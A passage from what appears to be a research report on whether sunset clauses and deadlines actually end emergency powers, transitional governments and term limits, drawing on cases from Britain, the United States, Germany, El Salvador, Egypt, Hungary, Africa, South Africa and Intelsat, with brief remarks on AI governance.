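| Pandemic Acts, Scotland, 2020 | 6 months | Four | 30 months | Ended in 2022, a year after the original limit | Renewal |

### How legislatures debated renewal

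Members of Parliament paid more attention to creating emergency powers than to renewing them. Ní Cheallacháin counted 42 speeches over six hours in the main debate on the 1974 bill. The later renewal debates averaged 13 speeches, lasted no more than two hours, and tended to draw the same few opponents. She also found that, of the 667 MPs who spoke in 85 counter-terrorism debates between 1973 and 2019, about half spoke in only one debate, usually straight after an attack, and only 136 spoke in four or more.

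The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses*, from a research project on the review of counter-terrorism law, gives some extreme cases of renewals that received little parliamentary scrutiny. When the House of Lords debated the renewal of indefinite detention in 2003, four members spoke, including the minister who had proposed it. Thirteen MPs attended the first renewal debate on control orders in 2006. In 2016, a Commons committee spent 32 minutes considering whether to continue the milder successor to control orders for another five years.

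Such figures can mislead, since a short debate may mean that nearly everyone agrees. But members also complained that they lacked the information to decide. In the 2009 debate on renewing 28-day detention, Baroness Neville-Jones said she could not support a change that might affect security after so short a discussion and without knowing the current terrorist threat. That change would have been letting the longer limit lapse, so her lack of information favoured renewal. She was security minister when the power lapsed in 2011. In 2016 Richard Arkless, a new MP, said he had expected to hear how well the successor to control orders had worked over five years, but that nobody had told the committee.

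The UK Parliament debated the Coronavirus Act for just over 13 hours, compared with more than 58 for the counter-terrorism law of 2001, according to the COVID-19 Review Observatory's *Renewing powers under the Coronavirus Act 2020* (2021). Ministers promised that six-monthly reviews would provide the missing scrutiny. For the first review, in September 2020, Lock and colleagues report that the Commons had 90 minutes, and a separate dispute about lockdown regulations took up much of the debate. For the second, in March 2021, it had 210 minutes, but members had to consider four other motions in the same debate, including one on new lockdown rules. The House of Lords had no vote in either review.

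The government published its 68-page report for the second review only three days beforehand. In it, the government made the serious mistake of announcing the end of regulations that let the authorities keep fingerprints and DNA profiles for longer on national security grounds. One MP welcomed this in the debate, and no minister corrected him. Almost four weeks later, with Parliament in recess, the government published a correction saying that one of the two sets of regulations would continue.

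Members also had to accept or reject all the temporary provisions together. When the bill was passing, the Conservative MP David Davis warned that they might have to approve one or two bad measures to keep eight good ones. A year later, the health secretary told MPs that a vote against renewal would end protection from eviction, remote court hearings and full sick pay for people in isolation. But after such a vote, the Act would have given ministers 21 days to end the provisions, and Parliament could have used that time to re-enact the ones it wanted. Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, had drafted a replacement bill, but the Commons never debated it.

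Lock and colleagues want MPs to be able to end some powers and keep others. That would have helped here, but legislators who can amend a renewal don't always use that ability to limit it. The French Parliament extended its state of emergency through ordinary bills, which members could amend. After the Nice attack, the government asked for three more months, and conservative members successfully pressed for six.

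MPs also neglected the opportunities for scrutiny they had. In the second review they hardly mentioned the government's reports or the many inquiries parliamentary committees had already held into the pandemic. In *Parliament, the Pandemic, and Constitutional Principle in the United Kingdom*, Grez Hidalgo, de Londras and Lock blame both the ministers who limited scrutiny and the MPs who made too little use of the opportunities that remained, rather than the emergency itself.

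Molloy and colleagues conclude that sunset clauses can protect democracy only if they are clearly drafted and lead to a substantive review. They find that the usual wording requires a vote but no examination of how the power has worked. They recommend that the law specify what the review must cover, when it must happen and who will carry it out. For sensitive powers they suggest an independent reviewer, using the British law that replaced control orders in 2011 as their model. Legislators would still have to read the reviewer's evidence before voting, and a committee spent 32 minutes on the renewal of that same British law.

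Better reviews may also improve a power without ending it. In 2003 Australia gave its intelligence agency special powers to question and detain people, with an expiry date in 2006 and a compulsory review by a committee of government and opposition members. The committee advertised for submissions, held hearings and made 19 recommendations, including better access to lawyers. The government accepted six in full and six in part, and Parliament renewed the powers for ten years. The review was a success by Finn's standard of informed deliberation, but it would not have reassured someone who feared that the powers would become permanent.

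France and Canada also suggest that a good review does not determine whether a legislature keeps emergency powers. The French National Assembly's law committee monitored the state of emergency closely from the start. In January 2016 its chairman reported that most of the expected benefit of the exceptional measures had already passed, but Parliament renewed them five more times. In Canada, the Commons rejected the two powers after its own subcommittee had advised keeping them.

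Even a conscientious legislature may not be able to tell whether a preventive power works. Ní Cheallacháin found that when violence fell, supporters of the Prevention of Terrorism Act took this as proof that its powers were effective and still necessary, while opponents took it as proof that the powers were no longer needed. MPs had never agreed whether the law was meant to eliminate terrorism, reduce it or condemn it. Governments also feared criticism if they gave up a power and an attack followed. A power to halt AI training would create the same difficulty, because both sides could cite a year without a disaster as evidence.

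### What the lapsed powers had in common

Several of the powers that ended had been used rarely or never, including both Canadian powers and, in its last years, 28-day detention. The Department of Health and Social Care says ministers considered how often they had used a pandemic power before ending it early. But disuse does not always end a power. The US Congress renewed the "lone wolf" surveillance rule six times although no investigation had relied on it.

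The government's lack of a majority mattered in Canada only because the largest opposition party had turned against the powers. Britain's Labour government also lacked a majority for much of the late 1970s, but it had no trouble renewing the Prevention of Terrorism Act. Ní Cheallacháin found broad agreement across the Commons that renewal was appropriate.

A visible end to the danger probably helped the pandemic laws expire. Vaccines let ministers say the emergency was over, whereas no government can easily announce the end of terrorism. However, the conflict in Northern Ireland reached a fairly clear end in 1998, and Parliament still made the temporary terrorism powers permanent two years later. They had covered international terrorism since 1984, so peace in Northern Ireland no longer removed the case for them.

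Whether the government wants to keep a power may matter more than any of these factors. British ministers let 28-day detention lapse and chose to end most of the Coronavirus Act. Canada's legislature was the only one to refuse a government that wanted to keep its powers, and those powers had produced no arrests and no hearings. No legislature in the table's eight cases used an expiry date to take away a power that the government both valued and regularly used.

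These cases can't establish how often that happens. Six of the eight come from the United Kingdom, and the British counter-terrorism laws descend from one another, so they are hardly independent. Long-lasting emergency laws also attract more study than laws that expire without a dispute. Cases from eighteenth-century Britain would look quite different, because Parliament usually suspended habeas corpus only briefly. The evidence on modern counter-terrorism laws is somewhat broader. Molloy and colleagues cite an international study in which Finn found that such laws very rarely expire. That study predates the pandemic, when governments had much better reasons to want their emergency powers to end.

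## What happens when the holder of a power decides on its renewal?

Canada's House of Commons could refuse to renew two counter-terrorism powers because the government did not control it. An American president can renew a national emergency alone, by signing a notice. In Nazi Germany, and more recently in El Salvador, Egypt and Hungary, the legislature had to vote on renewal, but the holder of the power dominated it. Emergencies renewed in either of these last two ways have usually lasted until the holder chose to end them or lost office.

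### The National Emergencies Act

In the early 1970s the United States was still formally in four national emergencies. Franklin Roosevelt had declared one over the banking crisis of 1933, and Harry Truman had declared another over the Korean War in 1950. Richard Nixon had added two, over a postal strike in 1970 and the balance of payments in 1971. A Senate committee counted about 470 statutory provisions that gave the president extra powers during an emergency. The National Emergencies Act of 14 September 1976 ended the powers that rested on those declarations after a two-year delay, with an exception for pending proceedings.

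Under the Act, the president declares a new emergency and names the statutes whose powers he means to use. The most important is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets him freeze foreign assets and block transactions. The emergency ends on its first anniversary unless, in the 90 days before, he publishes a notice of continuation in the *Federal Register* and sends it to Congress. He can renew the emergency this way every year, without limit and without Congress's approval, so the person who holds the powers also decides whether they expire.

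Congress thought the National Emergencies Act of 1976 let it overrule the president. Simple majorities in both chambers could end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. The Niskanen Center's *There's bipartisan consensus on reforming the national emergency system* describes several similar laws from the 1970s, under which the executive branch told Congress what it intended to do and Congress could block it without the president's consent.

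The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which a president cannot veto. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a similar power, which the House had used to reverse the immigration service's suspension of a man's deportation. The court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. Concurrent resolutions are not presented to the president, so in 1985 Congress replaced them in the Act with joint resolutions, which a president can veto. Congress now needs two-thirds of each chamber to end an emergency that a president wants to keep, so 34 senators can keep one in force if every senator votes.

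The first serious test came in 2019. Congress had refused most of the money Donald Trump wanted for a wall on the Mexican border, so he declared an emergency to build it with military construction funds. The House voted to end the emergency by 245 to 182 and the Senate by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. A second attempt that autumn also failed. Joe Biden ended the emergency on his first day as president.

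Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023. Biden opposed the resolution but signed it, and he had already announced that he would end the emergency a month later. Congress has not yet ended an emergency over a president's determined opposition.

The Act also has a review clause, whose text suggests that each chamber will vote on every emergency every six months. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act*, both chambers have treated the clause as allowing a vote, not requiring one. If a member introduces a resolution, the committee in charge has 15 calendar days to report it. In March 2025 House leaders got around this deadline by having the House adopt a rule that no remaining day of that year's session would count as a calendar day for resolutions against the emergencies Trump had declared on 1 February to justify tariffs. The committee's 15 days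 could not run out, so members of the president's party avoided a vote on his tariffs.

The number of emergencies in effect has grown. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported an official tally of 30 in effect in February 2019 and 21 that had ended. PolicyRisk, a website that does not name its authors, puts the number at about 43 in April 2026. Jimmy Carter declared the oldest in November 1979, after militants in Tehran took American diplomats hostage. Iran released them in January 1981, but presidents of both parties have kept the emergency in effect for more than 45 years.

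Most of the long-running emergencies support economic sanctions that have wide backing in Congress. IEEPA requires a declared emergency for as long as the sanctions last, so a president who thinks the sanctions are still useful has to keep certifying that the emergency continues. Presidents do let some emergencies end, and 21 had ended by 2019. The annual renewal date has made this easy, but it has not put pressure on a president who wants to continue an emergency.

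Reformers want emergencies to end unless Congress approves them. POGO's fact sheet *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, for instance, proposes that new emergencies expire after 30 days without that approval.

### Section 122: a deadline the president could not move

American trade law contains an emergency power that the president cannot renew. It originated in the emergency Nixon declared in August 1971, when he put a 10% surcharge on imports to make other countries revalue their currencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974*, he lifted the surcharge after 127 days, once ten other countries had agreed terms. Importers had challenged the surcharge in court, so Nixon asked Congress for clearer authority. Section 122 allows a surcharge of up to 15% to address serious balance-of-payments problems, for no more than 150 days unless Congress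 extends it by law.

No president used Section 122 for half a century. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled by six to three that IEEPA did not authorise tariffs, which removed the legal basis for most of those Trump had imposed in 2025. Within hours he used Section 122 to impose a 10% surcharge on most imports, starting on 24 February. Anadolu Agency's *Why Trump's temporary global tariffs are expiring and what comes next* reports that he announced he would raise it to the 15% maximum but never changed the official order.

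The tariffs expired when their time limit ran out at 12:01 a.m. on 24 July. Wiseman (2026), in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall knocked down*, had reported that Congress was unlikely to extend them with midterm elections approaching and voters unhappy about the cost of living.

New tariffs took effect in the same minute, according to Intelligize's *Will Third Tariff Regime Charm the Courts?* The administration imposed them under Section 301 of the same 1974 act, which lets the government penalise countries for unfair trade practices after an investigation. It had concluded that about 60 economies were failing to keep out goods made with forced labour, and it set duties of 10% or 12.5% on their exports to the United States. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had said the proposed duties would cover nearly 99% of American trade.

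This is an unusually pure case of substitution, and the administration had planned it from the beginning. CBS News' *Trump's Section 122 tariffs could spur new legal battle, experts say* reported in February that officials meant to use the five months to prepare longer-lasting tariffs under other laws. The change of statute made little practical difference to many importers. A watch retailer told Axios, in *Small businesses launch new Trump tariff challenge* (2026), that the new duties would hamper his business "in the exact same way" as the previous two rounds.

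The deadline did force the government to do some legal work. Section 122 requires no investigation, whereas Section 301 requires findings about each country's practices, which opponents can dispute in court. The Liberty Justice Center, which represents two of the businesses suing, alleges that Greer chose the rates first and assembled the findings afterwards. The White House says that the tariffs lawfully target a failure to block forced-labour goods. The Hindustan Times' *Trump's Tariffs Put a Spotlight on Forced Labor. It Isn't Going Away* reports that Democratic officials from more than two dozen states had joined the opposition by October.

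If the courts uphold the new tariffs, the president will have exchanged a power limited to 150 days for one with a much looser limit. A trade lawyer quoted in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Small businesses file lawsuits against Trump's new sweeping tariffs* (2026) expects them to be around "for the long haul". Section 301 measures lapse after four years unless someone from an industry that benefits asks for them to continue. Industries asked in 2022, when the first of Trump's earlier tariffs on China reached that point, and those tariffs stayed.

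In theory, Trump also had the cruder option of letting the surcharge lapse, declaring a new balance-of-payments problem and starting another 150 days, as Ya Libnan's *Trump signals new tariffs plan "B". Here's how Section 122 works* (2026) pointed out. He did not try this, perhaps because Section 301 offered him more.

A power with a short time limit can also expire before the courts decide whether it was lawful. In May 2026 the US Court of International Trade ruled two to one that the Section 122 tariffs were illegal, because a trade deficit is not the kind of balance-of-payments deficit Congress meant. It gave relief to only three plaintiffs, and an appeals court suspended the ruling in June. Mondaq's *Tariff Recovery Litigation* listed the appeal as still open in October, almost three months after the tariffs expired. In December, McLoone (2026) reported in *Cos. Push To Secure Universal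 Temporary Tariffs Refunds* that two businesses were trying to sue for refunds on behalf of all importers who had paid.

An expired tariff power may be unusually easy to replace, since several laws authorise tariffs. A president whose expired power had no near equivalent would find it harder to carry on. Even so, the section did more than the National Emergencies Act ever has to make a president stop using a power he wanted, because he needed a vote he did not expect to win and had to look for authority elsewhere.

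### Legislatures that the holder controls

A required vote offers little protection if the holder of the power can choose who votes. In the extreme case, Germany's Enabling Act of March 1933 let Adolf Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. The Act was to expire on 1 April 1937, or earlier if another government took office. The second condition mattered to Hitler's conservative partners, who still held most of the cabinet posts and could assume that the Act would lapse if the coalition broke up.

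The Reichstag passed the Enabling Act of 1933 by 444 votes to 94. The government had arrested Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, Nazi stormtroopers stood in the hall, and only the Social Democrats voted against. Hitler's cabinet then used its new power to remove everyone who might later have refused a renewal. In July 1933 it made the Nazi Party the only legal party, by a law it never put before the Reichstag. The Act was due to lapse if the existing government was replaced. The leader of the main conservative party had left the cabinet a few weeks before the July law, which could have supported an argument that this had happened, but nobody was in a position to make it.

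In January 1937, a Reichstag made up of deputies from a single Nazi list extended the Enabling Act to 1941. Two years later it extended the Act again, to May 1943. When that date came, Hitler continued the power by his own decree. The expiry date never restrained the regime, which observed it for ten years, presumably because officials and judges found it easier to obey a government that kept up legal forms.

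The Enabling Act granted enough power to abolish the opposition, whereas in El Salvador President Nayib Bukele already controlled the institutions before the emergency. His party, New Ideas, won a large majority in the Legislative Assembly in 2021. On its first day the new assembly dismissed the attorney general and the five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber, which could have ruled on an emergency. In late March 2022, after gangs killed 87 people in three days, the assembly approved a state of exception. It suspended the right to a lawyer on arrest and let police hold suspects for 15 days, instead of three, before bringing them to a judge.

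The Salvadoran constitution limits a suspension of constitutional rights to 30 days. The assembly can extend it by another 30 days with a new decree if the circumstances that led to it persist. Deputies renewed one suspension 36 times in its first three years, during which the authorities arrested more than 85,000 people. With each renewal, deputies repeated the claim that the circumstances persisted, although the official number of homicides fell from 1,147 in 2021 to 114 in 2024.

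Bukele's supporters can reply that the renewals are democratic. Polls have found large majorities in favour of the policy, and voters gave New Ideas 54 of the 60 seats in the assembly in 2024. That is a serious point, and it distinguishes El Salvador from Germany in 1937. But the people with most reason to object are in prison or afraid of arrest. A 30-day term is also supposed to make the government prove its case again each month, and nobody has been able to enforce this because the country has no independent court and hardly any opposition deputies.

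Egypt's 2014 constitution is stricter. The president can declare a state of emergency for up to three months with parliament's approval, and can extend it once for another three months if two-thirds of the members agree. The drafters had good reason for the limit, since Egypt had been under a continuous emergency from 1981 to 2012. In April 2017, after bombs at two churches killed at least 45 people, President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi declared an emergency. Parliament extended it in July, it expired in October, and Sisi declared a new one two days later.

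He repeated this for four years, letting the emergency lapse every six months, sometimes for only a day or so, and then declaring a new one to restart the count. Parliament, in which Sisi faced almost no opposition, approved each declaration. Commentators thought the same manoeuvre possible under Section 122, and it works wherever a rule limits how long a declaration can last but does not require an interval before the next.

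Hungary's government moved between legal bases for its emergency powers. In March 2020 parliament passed a pandemic law, by 137 votes to 53, that let Viktor Orbán's government rule by decree until the government itself declared the danger over. After sharp criticism abroad, the government ended this "state of danger" in June. On the same day parliament created a separate state of medical crisis, which the government could declare and prolong by itself. A second state of danger began in November 2020 and was extended several times, lasting until the spring of 2022.

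In May 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Hungary's parliament amended the constitution to add war in a neighbouring country to the grounds for a state of danger, and Orbán announced one the same day. Under rules that took effect that November, the government could declare a state of danger for 30 days, after which two-thirds of parliament had to approve each extension of up to 180 days. Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its ally held two-thirds of the seats and renewed the state of danger twice a year. The government used it for matters remote from the war, such as taxes on the profits of banks and retailers. The extension passed in autumn 2025 ran until May 2026, so the next decision would come after the general election in April.

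A two-thirds requirement is meant to make parties agree, but it constrains a government only while the opposition holds more than a third of the seats. Three of these four countries had such a requirement at some stage. In each of them, electoral rules, popularity or repression had given the leader's side enough seats to meet it without opposition votes.

### States of emergency and democratic decline

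These cases are notorious, and relying on them alone would exaggerate the danger. Nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions, and governments often use them for floods, epidemics or riots without lasting harm. Lührmann and Rooney (2021), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency than outside one.

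The 75% is a relative increase in risk. If a democracy had a 4% chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year, it would have a 7% chance in a year of emergency, so most emergencies would pass without a decline. The finding is still substantial, and it fits the argument that emergencies give an elected leader a lawful way to avoid courts and legislatures.

The war, insurgency or economic collapse that leads a government to declare an emergency may damage democracy directly, so an association between emergencies and democratic decline does not show that the emergencies caused it. Across 82 countries in Europe, the Americas and Australasia between 1970 and 2014, civil liberties tended to weaken after terrorist attacks, but new counter-terrorism laws had no reliable association with a further loss. A study of the laws alone could have wrongly attributed to them the effects of the attacks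 or of the government's other reactions.

Leaders who intend to weaken democracy may also be more inclined to declare emergencies. In El Salvador the assembly dismissed the judges ten months before the state of exception began. Hungary's democracy had been declining for a decade before the pandemic. Both governments gained powers from the emergency, but democracy might not have recovered even if no emergency had been declared.

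Researchers can reduce these problems by accounting for earlier trends and the severity of the crisis, but they cannot observe a leader's intentions, and emergencies do not occur at random. The 75% figure also combines emergencies that a president can renew alone with those that need an independent vote. In the data on constitutions, countries where a government can easily declare an emergency tend to have a worse record on torture and political killing, but countries whose constitutions give the government more power during an emergency tend to have a better one. This is possibly because governments with few lawful emergency powers act outside the law. Causation could also run the other way, since stable democracies may be more willing to write broad emergency powers into their constitutions.

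### How these powers ended

Several emergencies ended because the holder no longer needed them. In October 2021, President Sisi announced that Egypt's state of emergency would end, describing the country as an oasis of security. Within days, parliament widened the president's powers under a counter-terrorism law. It also made permanent a temporary 2014 law under which the army guards public facilities and military courts try civilians accused of attacking them. As in France, some of the emergency powers became part of ordinary law when the emergency ended.

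Courts have more often limited what the holder of an emergency power can do than ended the emergency itself. In February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under IEEPA, but the emergencies he had declared to justify them stayed in force.

Changes of leader have ended emergencies that legislatures did not. Biden, once elected, ended the border emergency that Congress had twice failed to stop. In India, Indira Gandhi's government proclaimed an emergency in June 1975, jailed opposition leaders and censored the press. Parliament, with many of its opposition members in prison, used the emergency to postpone the election due in 1976. Gandhi unexpectedly called one for March 1977, apparently confident of winning, and lost. Her government revoked the emergency before it left office, and the next parliament amended the constitution so that an emergency would lapse unless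 two-thirds of the members voting renewed it every six months. Gandhi could have delayed the election further, so the emergency ended this way because she misjudged her chances.

Germany's Enabling Act lasted until the country's total defeat. The Allied occupation authorities repealed it in September 1945.

Egypt's earlier emergency shows that an expiry date that never constrained a ruler can still matter after he has gone. Hosni Mubarak's parliaments renewed the emergency for three decades, the last time in 2010 for two years. A popular uprising forced Mubarak out in February 2011, and the generals who took over kept the emergency in place. The parliament that had always renewed it no longer existed, and it expired on 31 May 2012 because nobody extended it, so opponents did not have to win a repeal vote against the army's wishes. Two weeks later the justice ministry issued a decree that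 let military police arrest civilians, but a Cairo court suspended it before the end of June.

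## Do transitional authorities give up power on the promised date?

Some deadlines apply to a whole government instead of one of its powers. In an early example, the Roman historian Livy writes that in 451 BC the Romans suspended their ordinary offices for a year and gave ten men, the decemvirs, supreme authority and the task of writing down the city's laws. Citizens gave up the right of appeal and the tribunes who normally protected them. The ten men governed fairly, published ten tables of laws and left on time. But many people thought the code was incomplete, so the assembly elected another board of ten for the following year. Appius Claudius, a member of the original board, presided over the election and got himself chosen again.

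The new board wrote two more tables but never held an election for its successors, and it stayed in office when its year ended. Two senators correctly objected that its members were now legally private citizens, but no other magistrate could act on the objection. The decemvirs fell only after neighbouring peoples attacked and they had to raise an army. The soldiers fought badly for commanders they hated. When Appius tried to seize a young woman named Verginia, the troops and much of the population withdrew to a hill outside Rome until the ten resigned in 449 BC.

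Livy wrote more than four centuries later, and modern historians doubt much of his account, including whether the new board ever existed. In his telling, the Romans erred by suspending every office whose holder could have replaced the decemvirs when their term ended.

### Transitional governments with published deadlines

Soldiers overthrew Mali's elected president in August 2020 and accepted an 18-month transition, with elections in February 2022. Their leader, Colonel Assimi Goïta, removed the civilian interim president in another coup in May 2021, and his government then proposed staying for up to five more years. In January 2022 ECOWAS, the bloc of West African states, closed its members' borders with Mali and froze the country's assets. It lifted those sanctions in July, after Mali published a timetable with a presidential election in February 2024. Five months before that vote, the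 government postponed it for "technical reasons" and set no new date. ECOWAS had given up most of its leverage in return for the timetable, so it had little left to enforce it. In July 2025 an appointed transitional parliament gave Goïta a five-year term, renewable without an election.

Burkina Faso had two coups in 2022. The officer who led the January coup agreed with ECOWAS to hand over power by July 2024. Captain Ibrahim Traoré overthrew him in September and promised to keep to that deadline. In May 2024 a national conference called by Traoré's government extended the transition by five years and allowed him to stand in the election that would end it.

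South Sudan's transition began with a 2018 peace deal between two armed rivals, President Salva Kiir and Riek Machar. They formed a unity government in 2020, with elections due in December 2022. The parties moved the vote to December 2024 and then to 22 December 2026. On 14 November, the day voter registration was due to start, the election commission postponed the vote again, to 11 February 2027, according to ABC News' *South Sudan postpones first national elections again, to February 2027* (2026). The commission said it needed more time to distribute registration materials and open registration centres. Fakti's *South Sudan postpones elections to February 11, 2027* notes that the extended transition expires that February, so another postponement would probably require another extension.

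By then the arrangement the election was supposed to end had collapsed. Machar has been under house arrest since March 2025 and is on trial for treason and murder, which he denies. A caretaker administration replaced the unity government in September 2026.

Observers disagree about whether South Sudan should vote. The New Arab's *South Sudan postpones first national elections until February* reports that the United Nations has warned an election could set off widespread conflict. In allAfrica's *South Sudan's First Elections Won't Be Perfect* (July 2026), Jan Pospisil argued that another delay could be riskier than a flawed vote. Both dangers look real. Those who want to wait for safer conditions are relying on Kiir to create them, but he stays in office as long as they are missing.

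Leaders can also hold the promised election and keep power by winning it. General Brice Oligui Nguema took over Gabon in August 2023 and set a two-year transition. He held the presidential election four months early, in April 2025, and won more than 90% of the vote. In Guinea, Mamady Doumbouya's military government issued a charter in 2021 that barred the government's members from standing for election. A new constitution in 2025 removed the ban, and Doumbouya won the election that December.

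| Country | Start of transition | Promised election or handover | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | August 2020 | February 2022, then February 2024 | No election; five-year renewable term for the leader from 2025 |
| Burkina Faso | January 2022 | July 2024 | Extended to July 2029 |
| South Sudan | February 2020 | December 2022, December 2024, December 2026 | Now set for February 2027 |
| Guinea | September 2021 | December 2024 | Held December 2025; the leader won |
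| Gabon | August 2023 | August 2025 | Held April 2025; the leader won |

These five cases are recent and prominent, so they may give too bleak a picture. The political scientists Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans studied what follows successful coups and found that before 1991 the new rulers usually entrenched themselves, whereas most later coups they studied led to competitive elections, soonest in the countries that depended most on Western aid. But their data don't show whether leaders kept to the election dates they had announced, and they end before the coups in the table. Mali and Burkina Faso have since expelled French troops, turned to Russia for military help and left ECOWAS, so the outside pressure that Marinov and Goemans thought important is now much weaker there.

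### Presidents at the end of their terms

Researchers have better data on presidential term limits, which also test whether someone in power will leave on a date fixed in advance. *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins, 2011) examined 644 heads of state who had faced such limits since 1875. Of these, 292 left early, about half by ordinary means such as losing an election and almost a third through coups and other irregular means.

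The other 352 reached their limit, and about three-quarters of them left without trying to stay. Of the 89 who tried, 71 succeeded, most of them by amending the constitution (29) or replacing it (27). Those who amended it typically gained about four extra years, those who replaced it about six, and the few who suspended it ten. Ginsburg and colleagues conclude that term limits work well in established democracies. They also acknowledge that in about one case in eight the president overstayed by breaking with the constitutional order instead of amending it.

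Since 2000, presidents have tried to overstay more often than in the older study, but have succeeded less often. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) covers 234 presidential terms that were due to expire in 106 countries. About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their term tried to stay; outside the strongest democracies, about half did. Of the 60 attempts, 40 succeeded, or 67%, compared with 80% in the older study. The rate may be lower because Versteeg and colleagues searched each country for failed attempts, which are easy to miss in historical data.

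None of these presidents openly ignored the constitution. Forty tried to amend it, and 25 succeeded. Five introduced a new constitution and claimed that their earlier terms no longer counted, which worked every time. Six asked the courts to remove the limit through interpretation, and five succeeded. Three delayed the election, and all three stayed in office. Six tried to govern through a loyal successor, as Vladimir Putin did through Dmitry Medvedev, but four failed.

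All sixteen attempts to abolish term limits succeeded, while eleven of the fifteen attempts to add a single term failed. This is probably because presidents who were sure of their strength asked for more.

Popular resistance stopped most of the failed attempts. Parties, unions, students and clergy can unite against a constitutional amendment because it happens in public. In 2014 protesters in Burkina Faso burned down the parliament building as lawmakers prepared to let President Blaise Compaoré run again, and he fled. Traoré met no comparable protest when he extended his rule in 2024, but by then the country was at war with jihadist groups and his government was conscripting its critics.

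Courts were much less effective. Versteeg and colleagues found only one court that had stopped a president. Colombia's Constitutional Court blocked a third term for Álvaro Uribe in 2010. Niger's court also tried, but the president overrode it. In 30% of the cases where the president succeeded in staying in power, courts helped him do so.

A term limit can fail even when it is part of a peace settlement, as it did in Tajikistan. The accord that ended the country's civil war in 1997 restricted the president to a single seven-year term, so that the Islamist opposition would have a chance at the office. President Emomali Rahmon was due to leave in 2006, but he held a referendum in 2003 that allowed him two more terms and another in 2016 that removed the limit for him. The opposition had disarmed by then, so it had little means of enforcing the accord.

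Term limits might hold better if they required leaders to leave only temporarily. Dixon and Landau (2020) argue in *Constitutional End Games* that would-be authoritarian presidents comply more readily with such limits because they can hope to return, and that their absence gives rivals time to grow stronger. The four leaders who failed to govern through a chosen successor lend this some support, although Putin did return and is still president.

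### South Africa's interim constitution

The parties to South Africa's transition kept their deadline. In 1992 Joe Slovo, a communist leader allied with the African National Congress (ANC), proposed "sunset clauses" under which the ANC would share power with the governing National Party for a fixed number of years and protect the jobs of white civil servants. The negotiators largely adopted this plan in the interim constitution of 1993, which took effect with the first democratic election in April 1994. Any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could claim posts in the cabinet until 1999. Parliament's two houses, sitting together as a Constitutional Assembly, had two years to write a permanent constitution and needed a two-thirds majority to pass it.

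The interim constitution would have stayed in force if they had missed the deadline, and the negotiators had agreed on a series of steps for breaking a deadlock. A panel of experts would first look for a compromise. If that failed, a simple majority could put its own text to a referendum, where it needed 60% of the vote. If voters rejected it, the country would hold a new election, and the next Assembly would have a year to pass a text with a 60% majority. A small party could therefore delay agreement for a while, but it risked ending up with a text it liked less.

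The Assembly passed the new constitution on 8 May 1996, just within the two-year deadline, by 421 votes to 2. The Constitutional Court then had to certify that the text complied with 34 principles agreed in 1993. In September the court refused, partly because the text left the provinces with substantially less power than before. The Assembly amended the text within five weeks, the court approved the new version in December, and it took effect in February 1997.

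The ANC had won 63% of the vote in 1994 and held just under two-thirds of the Assembly, so it could not pass a constitution alone. But it had good reason to finish on time, because it would gain power when the transition ended. It expected to win the next election, and the permanent constitution did not oblige it to share the cabinet after 1999. The National Party left the government in mid-1996, partly for that reason.

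The National Party had given up more in 1994, when it handed over control of the state. Sanctions, debt and unrest had made it very hard to govern without the ANC's consent. The interim constitution also made giving up power less risky for officials, because it promised an amnesty for political crimes and protected officials' jobs and pensions. An officer who hands over power after a coup often has no such assurance and may face trial.

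### Intelsat's interim agreements

The satellite organisation Intelsat is a clearer case of a dominant party accepting a loss. It began in 1964 under an interim agreement that obliged its parties to negotiate a lasting one later. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts how the bargain came about and suggests Intelsat as a precedent for an international AI project.

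President Kennedy wanted a quick success in the space race after the Soviet Union put the first man in orbit in April 1961. The United States was already ahead in communications satellites, and officials hoped that a global network would win the country influence in the developing world. They also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a system that served only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company with three presidential appointees on its board of 15, to set up the network with other nations. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. They accepted American dominance in return for a promise to renegotiate. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the US negotiators tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

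Comsat managed the system, and members' votes depended on how much they were expected to use it, which gave the United States 60.1% of the vote at the start. Later members could receive no more than 17% in total, so the American share could not fall below 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets and the type of satellite, needed 12.5 percentage points of support beyond the American vote, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if members had not agreed within 60 days.

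Intelsat's interim agreement set deadlines for negotiating a replacement but had no fixed end date. Under the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), Intelsat's governing committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969. The United States then had three months to convene a conference, and members would try to have a new agreement in force by 1 January 1970. If the talks had failed, the interim agreement would have continued, because it remained in effect until a definitive one replaced it. COMSAT's *Accession, Supersession and Buy-Out Under the Definitive Arrangements* (1969), a lawyers' draft for the American delegation, interpreted that clause the same way. The committee also had to consider in its report whether to make the interim arrangements permanent.

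This default favoured the United States. No new agreement could bind the country without its signature, so it could have kept its majority for as long as the other members were willing to stay. Delegates met for talks in Washington in early 1969 and again in early 1970, when a compromise proposed by Japan and Australia became the basis for a draft. They agreed the final text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973, three years after the target.

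The American position changed considerably during that time. The U.S. government's opening proposal, *Definitive Arrangements for INTELSAT* (1967), offered to cap any member's vote at 50%. Major decisions would have needed two-thirds of the votes, so a member with half could still have blocked them.

| | Interim agreement, 1964 | US proposal, 1967 | Definitive agreement, 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
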